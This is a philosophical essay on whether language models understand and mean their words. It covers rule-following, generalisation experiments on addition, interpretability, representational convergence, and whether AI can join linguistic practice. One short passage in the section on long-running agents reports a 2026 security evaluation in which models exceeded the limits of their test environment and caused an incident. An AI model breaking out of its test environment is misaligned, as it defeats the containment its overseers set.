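
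The study tested ten models with openly available weights, from tiny ones to Llama-3.1-70B, and turned off the extended reasoning that the Qwen3 models offer. In the abstraction test, a model read a problem about Janet, who has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. It had to produce the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply its own formula to a problem about a laboratory selling ceramic blanks. There were 214 such pairs. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when they solved the second problem directly (91.6% and 90.2%), but scored 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas.

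Larger numbers made the models much worse at this. When the biggest quantity in each problem had thirteen digits, Qwen3-32B got 43.5% right and Llama-3.1-70B only 2.3%, though Llama still produced the correct formula for over 85% of the original problems. The models seem to have struggled with arithmetic rather than abstraction. Qwen3-32B did about as badly (45.3%) when it was given the same values and had to solve the large-number problems without first producing a formula.

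In the recursion test, Barman and colleagues gave each model a rule for adding two numbers column by column and asked it to write down every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero.

They also trained several smaller models on addition and tested them on numbers slightly longer than any they had trained on:

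| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | Correct with 1–2 more digits | Correct with 3–4 more digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with digit columns marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

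### A different rule or a limited capacity?

People make mistakes in long sums too, and we don't conclude that they mean quus. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) compares testing LLMs with testing infants and animals, who may have an ability but fail the test for it because of poor memory or motor control. It adds that a system can also pass a test without having the ability, by using shallow shortcuts.

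Barman and colleagues suggest looking at how a system's accuracy changes as the numbers get longer. If the system has the rule and only its memory or precision is limited, accuracy should decline gradually. If it has learned something tied to its training examples, accuracy should drop suddenly once the numbers are longer than those in the examples.

If a system had the same small chance of a slip in every column, its success rate at 35 digits would be its rate at five digits raised to the seventh power. For Qwen3-32B this predicts about 48%, not far above the actual 39%, so its decline is close to what careless but competent addition would produce. For Llama-3.1-70B it predicts about 25%, but the model got nothing right. Lucie-7B shows the clearest sudden drop. A constant rate of slips would have lowered its success rate by a few percentage points when the numbers grew from 30 digits to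 32, but the rate fell by 85 points.

Even a sudden drop may reflect a limited capacity, however. Marking which column each digit belongs to doesn't tell a model how to carry, yet it raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on slightly longer numbers from zero to 72.9%, so part of the problem was evidently keeping track of the columns. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't separate whether a model can represent longer numbers from whether it can apply the addition procedure to them. They take the improvement to support their view, because the extra structure, not the past examples, determined how the model went on. The question of whether a model with marked columns is still the same adder resembles the earlier one about Jones and a brain the size of the universe, though we let people use squared paper without doubting that they can add.

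The steps Qwen3-32B wrote down are more revealing than its scores. Asked to add 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote a zero in the result at every step, so its working came to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own working. This shows that it wasn't getting its answers by following the rule in the prompt. It may still grasp addition, just as a child who ignores the method on the worksheet and adds in her head may know what addition is.

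*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) argues that people can usually correct their errors when they think again, while a model's systematic errors have no such explanation. The addition results give this some support. Qwen3-32B got 26% of the 35-digit sums right when it answered immediately, but only 14% when it had to plan and calculate step by step in its own way. However, the experiment had switched off the model's extended reasoning, which is the closest thing it has to thinking again. Nobody gave people the same task, so it also isn't clear how much better they would do without paper.

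No score on these tests could answer Kripke's sceptic. A model that added 35-digit numbers perfectly would only have a longer finite record, which a quus-like function could also fit. Barman and colleagues make this point against ordinary benchmarks, but it applies equally to tests of abstraction and recursion. The results of these tests are better understood as evidence about how far particular models generalise. If a model's accuracy drops suddenly just past the training range, that is a good reason to doubt that it learned a general procedure, as it would be for a pupil, whatever we think of Kripke's argument.

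### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes internally. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use their findings to distinguish three levels of understanding, all of which involve grasping connections:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. The model has an internal "feature" that responds to all of them.
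- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects features with one another, so that the model represents the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, for example, and can keep track of changes.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule. Instead of memorising the facts, the model has a compact "circuit" that produces them.

Their main example of a concept is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and under descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and when the input was a picture of the bridge. These activations alone did not show whether the feature was for this bridge or for bridges or famous landmarks in general, which is a version of the qua problem. The researchers addressed this by checking that the feature's highest activity occurred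 only for this bridge.

A feature can respond to the right thing without affecting the model's output. Beckmann and Queloz therefore require that it play a causal role in the model's behaviour and that this role help explain the model's success. When researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on the feature in ordinary use, since no ordinary input would produce such a high value. A better test would be to switch the feature off and see whether the model gets questions about the Golden Gate Bridge wrong while still answering questions about other bridges correctly.

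Barman and colleagues tested whether they could read the last digit of a sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal state before it answered. They could do so 12.7% of the time after ordinary training, barely better than chance, and 84.8% of the time after special training. Yet the specially trained model got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than those in training. A model's internal state can therefore contain information about the answer without giving the model a procedure that works for longer numbers.

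Evidence for the highest level comes partly from "grokking", in which a small network may seem only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly start getting new cases right, usually while becoming simpler inside. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed one such network, which had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. It turned the numbers into rotations around a circle and combined the rotations. Large language models seem to be less systematic. According to research that Barman and colleagues cite, they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm. Beckmann and Queloz expect sophisticated and crude mechanisms to operate in parallel, which would also explain how a model can define a rhyme scheme but fail to use it.

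Finding a circuit for addition might not show that a model means plus. Kripke raised a similar problem for calculating machines. A machine is finite and can break down, so its behavior matches addition only up to a point, and we can call the rest a malfunction only by appealing to what its designer intended. Nobody designed the circuits in an LLM, but Beckmann and Queloz report a proposal that training can take the designer's place. On this proposal, training gives internal states functions by selecting them for their effects, so a state's failure to perform its function counts as a mistake. However, training rewards a model for only finitely many sums, and all of them might also fit some version of quus.

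The circuit would still be better evidence than the scores. A network that computed quus with a limit of 57 would need some part that detects whether a number has reached 57, and researchers can look for that part. They can't rule out every function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for the network to process, but nothing we could find in Jones's brain would rule out all such functions either.

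### Do separately trained models arrive at the same concepts?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that AI models' representations become more alike as the models get better, even when one model learns from images and another from text. They argued that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two models, they checked whether items close together in one were also close together in the other. Language and image models became more alike by this measure as the language models improved, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counted as strong alignment.

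The match between English and German word patterns, mentioned earlier, is a similar finding. Søgaard cites other matches between differently built language models, and between language models and recordings of brain activity. These matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the models have something in common.

Models may agree because they reflect the same world, but also because people produced the data they learned from. Language models learn from largely the same websites and books. Image models learn from photographs that people chose to take, often with captions that people wrote. Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it said was true. Treating two models' agreement about whales as confirmation is a little like this if both learned from the same text.

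The words discussed earlier can help separate the explanations. If models trained on recent text all represent Pluto as more like Ceres than like Mars, this could reflect the astronomers' 2006 vote as easily as Pluto itself. If they all group tomatoes with vegetables, they have learned how people cook. It would be more impressive if a language model agreed with a model trained only on chemical measurements, especially on a distinction that no writer had drawn. Even then, people would have chosen what to measure, and both networks might share a bias toward simple patterns. That bias would lead them to "green" rather than "grue", but it wouldn't show that anyone means "green".

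If the convergence does reflect real divisions in nature, it would support realism about natural kinds. It would also make it less mysterious how some properties could be easier to refer to than others, as Lewis proposed, since very different learners would keep finding them. It would not establish semantic realism, because something must still connect the word "water" with one of those divisions rather than another, and a constructivist can say that speakers' agreement does so.

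Semantic realism doesn't require convergence either. On an externalist view, people whose concepts of a seal differ can still refer to the same animals. Likewise, two models could organise what they have learned about seals quite differently and both have a concept of seals.

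## Can an AI system take part in the practice that gives words meaning?

If speakers' agreement connects "water" with one kind of liquid, an AI system could organise everything it has learned about water just as a chemist does and still not be one of those speakers, as the chemist is. The system's words might still refer to water, just as a name someone picks up from other people still refers to its bearer. But on a social view of meaning, understanding a word could require taking part in the practice that gives it meaning.

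### What membership could demand

Burge's patient, who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, does several things that a member of the practice might have to do. When the doctor says that arthritis affects only joints, he accepts the correction. He has to do more than withdraw one sentence. If he still expected arthritis pills to help his thigh, or had forgotten the correction by the evening, the doctor would doubt that he had taken it in. He also defers to people who know, accepting from a doctor what he wouldn't accept from a stranger. A chatbot that drops a correct answer whenever a user objects isn't deferring to anybody. The patient also has to stand by what he says. If he told his employer in March that arthritis kept him off work, the employer can ask him about it in June. Once he knows better, he can correct a friend who makes the same mistake.

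Theories of meaning differ in how much participation in the practice they require. Burge's argument requires only that a speaker be disposed to defer to others about what a word means. Brandom's account, on which speakers keep track of one another's commitments, seems to require full participation. The view Kripke finds in Wittgenstein requires less, since people can treat a speaker as meaning addition by "plus" once her answers agree with theirs often enough.

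Some people who clearly mean things by their words don't meet every demand. A very shy person may never correct anyone. A woman with severe amnesia can't stand by what she said this morning, but she still means water by "water". So failing to meet one of these demands wouldn't exclude an AI system, though a system that met none would have a weak claim to membership.

### The case against

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that LLMs stay outside the practice however capable they become. Starting from Brandom's account of assertion, he claims that three conditions hold whenever a person uses an LLM:

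1. Only the person enforces standards of correctness. She decides whether an output is accurate or appropriate, by criteria from practices the system doesn't share.
2. Only people have commitments. If someone acts on an output, the consequences attach to the people who endorsed or deployed it.
3. An output has standing only if a person takes it up. If she reads it and rejects it, it becomes a discarded claim. If nobody reads it, it has no standing at all.

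On this view, a user can judge an answer wrong, but the model hasn't made a mistake, because it never committed itself to anything.

A Canadian case from 2024 fits the second condition. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. But an airline also has to pay for what its human staff tell passengers, and we still count the staff as speakers. Fenoglio needs the stronger claim that an LLM can't answer for anything, even by withdrawing a statement that someone has shown to be false.

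Chatbots do produce text that withdraws earlier claims, but Fenoglio argues that participation depends on a speaker's social position, not on behaviour. To undertake a commitment, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction her, and she must bear the consequences if they stop believing what she says. He thinks no behavioural test could show that a system has this position, because he takes the rule-following argument to show that no fact about an isolated system determines whether it is following a rule.

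That argument applies equally to Jones in isolation, and the community accepts her because of how she answers, which is behaviour. The rule-following argument therefore supports, at most, the view that a system's standing depends partly on how a community treats it. Fenoglio rules out only that a system could acquire this standing through its own capabilities, and leaves open whether future institutions could grant it. This is much weaker than concluding that machines can't be members, and a community might still admit a system because of its capabilities.

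### What memory and long-running agents change

Many current AI systems keep records between conversations and work for long periods without supervision. Fenoglio regards this as workflow automation, because people still set the goals, permissions and stopping conditions. In July 2026, models in a security evaluation exceeded the limits of their test environment, which led to an incident at the AI company Hugging Face. Fenoglio points out that people had set the models' objective and configured their permissions, and that human institutions were accountable for the breach.

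Memory does the most to weaken his second condition. A chatbot that keeps no memory of past conversations can't be held to what it said yesterday. But suppose an AI purchasing agent that records its claims tells a laboratory that a drum contains distilled water, and a week later a technician finds tap water in it. The agent can withdraw the claim, notify everyone who relied on it, and check its other orders from that supplier. The laboratory can stop relying on the agent's claims about purity. This is close to what happens when a human buyer loses her colleagues' trust, although the agent may have nothing at stake.

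It is less clear whose commitment this is. The developer could replace the underlying model and leave the records in place, and the new model would then answer for claims the old one had produced. Perhaps the commitment belongs to something like an office, which different people can hold in turn. Companies make promises this way, but they do so through people who act on their behalf.

Tools pose some difficulty for the first condition. When an agent writes a program, claims that it works and then gets an error message, the agent can revise the claim before any person has judged it. Fenoglio could reply that people supplied the standard. But people also supply a pupil's standards, so the fact that people supplied a standard isn't enough to show that only the teacher enforces it.

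The third condition is the hardest to test. Fenoglio says that messages between agents have no meaning until a person receives and interprets them, and that taking people out of one step only postpones the interpretation. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for distilled water and receives a confirmation for tap water. It objects, and the supplier's agent changes the order, all without a person reading the messages. It seems natural to say that the first confirmation was wrong and that one agent corrected the other. Fenoglio can insist there was no error until a person looked, but then the third condition is part of his definition of communication and can't count as evidence that agents don't communicate.

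### Feedback as a way in

Feedback training, in which people rate a chatbot's answers, somewhat resembles the way adults correct a child's use of words. If the raters mark down every answer that mentions arthritis of the thigh, training changes the network so that such answers become rarer.

Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that chatbots can come to share human concepts by interacting with people. In 2023, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière took up the "vector grounding problem", Harnad's symbol grounding problem restated for systems that compute with lists of numbers. According to Søgaard, all three conclude that chatbots can understand words because of their links with people, but that models trained only to predict text can't.

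According to Søgaard, Butlin uses three criteria. A chatbot must defer to experts, so that it tends to stop representing something as arthritis if it learns that experts don't count it as arthritis. It must treat different uses of a word as being about the same thing without having to work this out. And its representations must vary with the things they represent. Søgaard replies that a model trained only on text can meet all three criteria if "experts" includes authors. If such a model predicts that a medical textbook will mention arthritis of the thigh, and the textbook doesn't, training adjusts the model.

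The two kinds of training still differ. Text prediction adjusts a model towards whatever an author wrote, whether the author was a rheumatologist or a quack, while raters respond to the model's own answers, as the doctor responds to the patient. But raters may reward a confident mistake because it reads well, and their judgements stop changing the network when training ends. Feedback training therefore gives a system some openness to correction and perhaps some deference. By itself, it doesn't make a system stand by its earlier claims or correct anyone else.

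### Two identical models

Søgaard's main objection to restricting understanding to chatbots is a thought experiment. Suppose a model, A, already handles conversation so well that feedback training leaves all its parameters unchanged, and call the result B. The two models are identical, but under this restriction only B understands language, because only B has been through feedback training. People then upload both models, and others copy the copies until thousands of identical files exist. Whether a file understands language would then depend on which model it originally came from, which Søgaard finds absurd.

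He also imagines that two firms adjust copies of the same model, one to make it non-sexist and the other to make it socialist, and the results happen to be identical. Would the same sentence mean different things depending on which copy produced it? If an externalist answers that feedback counts only when it changes the model, a tiny change to one setting out of a billion could be the only difference between a model that understands and one that doesn't.

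An externalist can reply that externalism has always been about identical things with different histories. Burge's patient has the same body and experiences in both communities, and a perfect forgery is physically identical to a real banknote. If it were absurd for identical systems to differ in meaning, these cases would refute externalism even without the example of computers.

Søgaard's first case is harder than these because A and B belong to the same community and have the same things around them. The only difference is that raters checked B, which left no trace on it. They would have corrected B if it had gone wrong, so the check may give B a status that A lacks, just as a driver who has passed her test has a licence that an equally good driver who hasn't taken it lacks. But grasping a concept seems more like being able to drive than like having a licence, so the check doesn't seem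 to give B a grasp of concepts that A lacks.

Externalists would do better to drop the claim that feedback is necessary. If the history of the training text is enough for reference, as Mandelkern and Linzen think, A and B mean the same thing. So do the two firms' models, because both firms took their words from English. Their meanings would differ only if one firm's raters came from a community like the one Burge imagined, where "arthritis" also covers the ailment in the thigh, and the training left that case untouched. Externalists already accept this result for people. They can also accept that there is no sharp point at which small changes make a system a member of a language community, since no single correction turns a child into a speaker. Søgaard's objection then counts against giving feedback a special role but does little to weaken externalism in general.

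### Can LLM agents form a convention among themselves?

Agents might also develop a practice of their own. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with a "naming game", which researchers had earlier used to study how groups of people settle on a shared name. Each population had 24 agents, all running on the same LLM. At each step the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a "name" from ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent had a record of its last five games, including both players' choices and its own score. Agents were told to maximise their points but not that they were part of a population.

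The experiment used three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Populations of each model came to agree on a single letter. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longest, and the others reached agreement within 15 rounds of the population. Agreement also emerged in populations of up to 200 agents and with all 26 letters available. With 26 letters, every population settled on A because individual agents were strongly biased towards it from the start.

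Some letters won more often even when individual agents showed no preference for them. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which isn't distinguishable from chance, but 56.3% of the time by the third. The bias came from how the agents reacted to the results of earlier games. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next only 45% of the time.

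Flint Ashery and his co-authors then added agents that always played the rival letter. Overturning an established name took between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports results from the game with more models. In two models no convention formed, and in two others no committed minority of any size tested could overturn one. The models that agreed did so between two and 28 times faster than the standard mathematical model of the game, which takes a median of 2,076 interactions.

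Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the LLMs may have recognised the game from their training text and reproduced the known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they questioned described itself as playing against a single partner. With a single partner, the best plan is to keep the first letter that works. If agents in a population had rigidly followed that plan, different pairs would have stuck to different letters. A memorised result also wouldn't explain why a minority could change the name. This is a good reply to the objection that the agents reproduced a known result, although they may well have learned from human text to repeat choices that succeed.

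The agents' agreement meets some of Lewis's conditions for a convention. They all conform, and agreeing on another letter would have earned just as many points. They also have the preferences Lewis required, if following an instruction to maximise points counts as having a preference. An agent whose last five partners all played M has some reason to expect M from the next one. But Lewis required common knowledge across the population, and these agents don't know that there is a population. Flint Ashery and colleagues define a convention more loosely, as the outcome everyone expects when two or more equivalent actions are possible. The lack of common knowledge wouldn't matter by Skyrms's standards, which allow signalling among bacteria.

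Even a convention that met all of Lewis's conditions wouldn't give these letters a meaning. The sexton uses his lantern to tell Revere which way the soldiers are coming, but an agent that plays M isn't telling its partner anything, and the "name" M doesn't refer to anything. The agreement is more like driving on the right than like speaking a language. The agents also don't criticise one another. Fenoglio calls the result a stabilised pattern that still needs human uptake to count as a norm. He seems right that the pattern isn't yet a norm, but the fact that the agents don't correct one another explains this without appeal to human uptake.

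Another kind of experiment is closer to the lantern example. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained two agents that started with no language. Each agent could observe only its own state but needed to know its partner's to succeed, and they could exchange only seven different signals. The signals came to carry mainly information about the sender's state. So machines can develop informative signals between themselves without being given human words, at least in a very small environment.

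### Machine text in human usage

AI systems may affect the practice even if they never become members of it, because people read what they produce and reuse it. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, collect estimates by Kobak, Liang and their colleagues of how much writing involved an LLM:

| Kind of text | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% of abstracts processed with an LLM |
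| Peer reviews for several AI conferences | 2023–2024 | 6.5% to 16.9% of the text substantially modified |
| United Nations press releases | Late 2024 | About 14% of the text |
| Corporate press releases | Late 2024 | Up to 24% of the text |

The estimates stop at the end of 2024, so they are a poor guide to today's shares. The figure for abstracts comes from comparing how often certain words appeared with how often earlier trends predicted they would. It can't be used to identify which abstracts involved an LLM.

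The effect may have reached speech. Yakura and colleagues, in a preprint that Liapis and Panagopoulos describe, found that words typical of LLM output have become more common in unscripted talk since the release of ChatGPT. In their experiments, people also picked up a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure. But the use of "delve" in scientific abstracts fell markedly after the word became known as a sign of ChatGPT's writing, perhaps because authors had begun to edit it out.

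None of this shows that any word has changed its meaning. Someone who says "delve into" where she used to say "look into" may mean what she always meant. The meaning of "delve" would change only if people started applying it to different things, such as a quick glance, or drawing different conclusions from it. Liapis and Panagopoulos, who make the same distinction, find substantial evidence of changes in word frequency and some evidence that assisted writers' phrasing is becoming more alike. They find no evidence yet of changes in the distinctions people draw or the inferences they accept.

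A wording can be frequent without being a norm. Liapis and Panagopoulos propose three signs that it has become one. People correct departures from it, they expect one another to use it, and institutions write it into templates, style guides or marking schemes. For example, teachers might adopt a chatbot's phrases for feedback and put them into the criteria for grading essays, so that pupils who write differently lose marks. There is no systematic evidence so far that this has happened.

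A norm of this kind could still leave meanings unchanged. For example, a marking scheme that requires "demonstrates" instead of "shows" regulates style. The norm would affect meaning if it governed what people may apply a word to. Suppose that chatbots regularly called pain in the thigh "arthritis", patients copied them, and doctors and dictionaries eventually accepted the usage. On Burge's view, the meaning of "arthritis" would then have changed, and we would use the word as his imagined community does.

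Liapis and Panagopoulos hold that machine output gains authority over what words mean only when people and institutions take it up. Belonging to the practice wouldn't by itself give a system that authority, because members don't all have an equal say. Burge's patient belongs to the practice, but his calling the pain in his thigh "arthritis" doesn't change what the word means. This inequality matters because LLMs produce so much text that, if every use counted equally, a developer could change the meaning of "arthritis" by retraining one model.

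## What would make it true that a machine understands?

A developer could retrain a chatbot to print "I understand" in every answer or in none, and neither change would show whether the chatbot understands. That depends on the machine and on whether "understand" has a definition, names a state whose nature nobody has discovered yet, or applies wherever competent speakers apply it.

Imagine a cooking assistant built on an LLM. It prints that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and when a user asks why, it gives lower air pressure as the reason. When she asks how long to boil an egg in La Paz, 3,600 metres up, it correctly gives a longer time than usual. But when she asks for a potato recipe, it gives the sea-level cooking time. Nobody has found any sign that it feels anything. Does it understand why food cooks more slowly in La Paz?

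### Explaining, applying, experiencing

If "understand" has a definition, being able to explain is an obvious candidate for one of its conditions, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, mentioned that examiners use oral exams to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion", and the assistant would do well in such an exam. But English speakers understand "the", and few of them could explain when to use it. The models in the potemkin experiment, meanwhile, often defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it.

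Perhaps a system understands if it applies what it knows. The assistant does this with the egg and not with the potatoes, so the definition would have to specify how reliable a system must be. Even perfect performance may not be enough. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) discusses Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a giant database of all possible exchanges. It would pass any test of conversation, but it is hard to believe that it would understand a word. LLMs don't work this way, but the example suggests that a definition must also cover how a system arrives at its answers.

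Other people think understanding requires experience, because it feels like something when a proof suddenly makes sense. Wittgenstein noticed, though, that a pupil can exclaim "Now I understand!" and then be unable to go on, and people read most sentences without any special feeling. Those who think experience matters can reply that the feeling needn't occur every time, as long as whoever understands is capable of experience. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) proposes a different restriction, that only living creatures literally have psychological states. That would exclude the assistant immediately. Requiring a capacity for experience wouldn't, but then we would have to determine whether the assistant has that capacity, which is at least as hard as determining whether it understands.

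Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts views of understanding by whether they base it on behaviour, on how a system's internal states are organised, or on its connections with perception and action. He adds that understanding comes in degrees, and that AI systems have an odd mix of strengths and weaknesses. They can solve research-level problems in mathematics and still claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A definition made for people, who usually progress more smoothly from beginner to expert, may give no sensible answer for such systems.

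There are two ways to choose between these definitions. One is to test them against clear cases, as when the example of the word "the" counted against requiring an explanation. But then our existing use of "understand" is the standard, and the definition only summarises it. The other is to stipulate a definition. A laboratory could announce that a system understands cooking if it answers 95% of the questions on some test correctly. That would settle whether the assistant understands in the laboratory's sense, but nobody else would have to adopt that sense. Astronomers had a body that could vote on the definition of "planet", but nobody has that kind of authority over "understand", so the choice of definition is itself what people disagree about.

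### A state we could discover

People could recognise gold long before they knew about protons, and they may likewise recognise understanding without knowing what it is. A teacher sees clear cases in pupils who can explain why food cooks slowly at altitude, adjust a recipe to allow for it, and notice when someone else hasn't. Perhaps "understand" names whatever state explains these pupils' success. In that case, the assistant understands if and only if it is in that state, and everyone could be wrong about whether it is, even people who use it daily.

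Research could then answer the question. Millière and Buckner recommend carefully controlled behavioural experiments and interventions on the network's internal states. For example, researchers could look for something in the assistant that represents air pressure, alter it, and see whether the cooking times it gives for eggs and potatoes both change. They would also need to know what goes on in the pupils' heads, which nobody can yet describe in comparable detail.

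The pupils all have human nerve cells with a certain chemistry, and those cells carry out some procedure that links pressure with boiling. Pointing at the pupils, even with a complete description of them, doesn't determine whether "understand" names the state of the cells or the procedure. This is the qua problem again. If the word names a state of human nerve cells, no computer understands anything, but if it names the procedure, the assistant might.

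Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, gave a reason not to tie mental words so closely to human brains. An octopus and a person can both be hungry, though their brains are very different, so hunger is unlikely to be one particular physical and chemical state. Similarly, a woman who loses the ability to follow speech after a stroke may regain it partly because other areas of her brain take over, and nobody says that she now only seems to understand. These examples suggest that understanding depends on the procedure rather than on the cells that carry it out, though they don't show how similar a machine's procedure would have to be to a person's.

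"Understand" might also name several states, as "jade" turned out to name two minerals. Explaining, adjusting recipes and spotting errors might each depend on a different state, and an LLM can do some of these things without being able to do the others. The assistant could then have one state and lack another, which would fit its success with the egg and its failure with the potatoes. The question of whether it "really" understands would have no answer until people settled which of these states the word covers.

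A more basic doubt is whether mental words depend on hidden natures at all. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, considered the idea that a word like "pain" belongs to an empirical theory that ordinary speakers presuppose. If it did, the theory might be false, and there might turn out to be no pains. He found this unacceptable and asked whether anyone could state even one of the theory's laws. "Understand" seems similar. If neuroscientists found that no single kind of state explained the clear cases of understanding, people would hardly conclude that no pupil had ever understood anything. They would judge by what pupils can do, which suggests that the word never depended entirely on what was inside the pupils.

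### The Chinese Room

John Searle thought he could show, without any research on brains or computers, that running a program is never enough for understanding. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He finds the shapes of the characters in the book, copies out the shapes it tells him to, and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. His argument is then short:

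1. Searle does everything that a computer running this program would do.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, a computer doesn't understand Chinese just by running the program.

According to the "systems reply" to Searle's Chinese room argument, Searle is only one part of the system that answers the questions. No single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either, and perhaps the whole system of man, rulebook and scrap paper does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply think his head would then contain two systems, and that the English-speaking one's failure to understand Chinese is poor evidence about whether the other understands it. When people suggested giving the system a camera and a body, Searle objected that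 the camera would only send him more symbols.

The two sides assume different things about the word "understand". Searle starts from an obvious difference between reading English and copying Chinese, and holds that brains produce understanding through their biology. He argues that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone wet. He treats the word as naming an underlying state, which he identifies from his own case, and assumes that this state is biological by nature. The systems reply makes sense if understanding depends on organisation. That could be because "understand" means being able to answer in the right sort of way, or because the organisation of a person's brain explains the clear cases of human understanding.

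If "understand" names a state whose nature we have yet to discover, Searle's confidence in his second premise doesn't help him much against the systems reply. *Could a machine think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) makes this objection with a story about a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. The moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, and light consists of such waves. The room stays dark, so a critic concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. He is wrong, because these waves oscillate too slowly and are too weak for anyone to see. Searle replied that physicists can explain how waves produce light, and that symbols, considered only as symbols, have no physical effects that could explain understanding. But a running program is a physical process too, so this reply seems to assume what he needs to show.

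Neither Searle nor his critics rely much on how people would talk about the Chinese room. A woman in Beijing who had exchanged letters with it for years would naturally say that her correspondent understands Chinese. If she opened the door and found Searle with his rulebook, she would stop saying that about him. It is harder to say whether she should also stop saying it about the whole room, because Chinese speakers have never had to decide whether a room can count as understanding their language.

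### Usage and behaviour

Turing opened his 1950 paper with the question "Can machines think?" He called it absurd to answer by taking a Gallup poll of how people commonly use "think", and he replaced the question with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. But he also predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed enough that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

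Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion, but he predicted that the use of words and educated opinion would change enough for people to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. These positions are consistent, because predicting what people will say is different from claiming that their saying it will make it true. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks the use of words has changed, since people now treat LLMs as they would treat a human expert, but that educated opinion hasn't yet followed.

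A social view of meaning doesn't have to rely on a poll of what people say, because people can use a phrase without meaning it literally. A driver who says "the satnav thinks we're in the river" will readily admit that it doesn't think. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) lists "the model figures out" among phrases that attribute human-like capacities to AI, but people can use that phrase non-literally too. It matters more whether they stand by the phrase when challenged and whether they reason from it. A cook who leaves the timing to an assistant because, she says, it understands altitude is using the word as more than a figure of speech.

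Wittgenstein wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations* that only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, can we say that it has sensations, sees or is conscious. Rapaport quotes his 1934 remark that the sentence "A machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as though we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. Both remarks are about where our mental words have a use, and neither claims that machines lack some inner ingredient.

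The assistant behaves like a human being only in its answers. It has no face and never flinches, so it is hard to see how "in pain" could apply to it. "Understand" is easier to extend. Wittgenstein's main example was a pupil learning to continue a series of numbers. We say that the pupil understands once he continues it correctly often enough, without first detecting a process in his mind. The assistant also gives correct continuations much of the time. But everyone who taught us the word "understand", and everyone they applied it to, was alive, and Wittgenstein doesn't say how much of that background can be missing before the word no longer applies.

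### Decisions about robots and submarines

Putnam concluded in 1964 that existing usage doesn't settle whether robots are conscious, and that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". He imagined robots with the same psychology as ours, meaning that their internal states are related to one another, to their senses and to their behaviour just as ours are. He rejected arguments that we must call these robots conscious, that we must not, and that we could never know whether they are.

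The decision is whether to treat the robots as members of our linguistic community. If we do, we can find out whether one of them is conscious in the same way we find out about each other. If we don't, nothing counts as a robot being conscious. Until we decide, the statement that robots are conscious is neither true nor false. Putnam preferred to include them, because he thought discriminating against robots for having hard parts was as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

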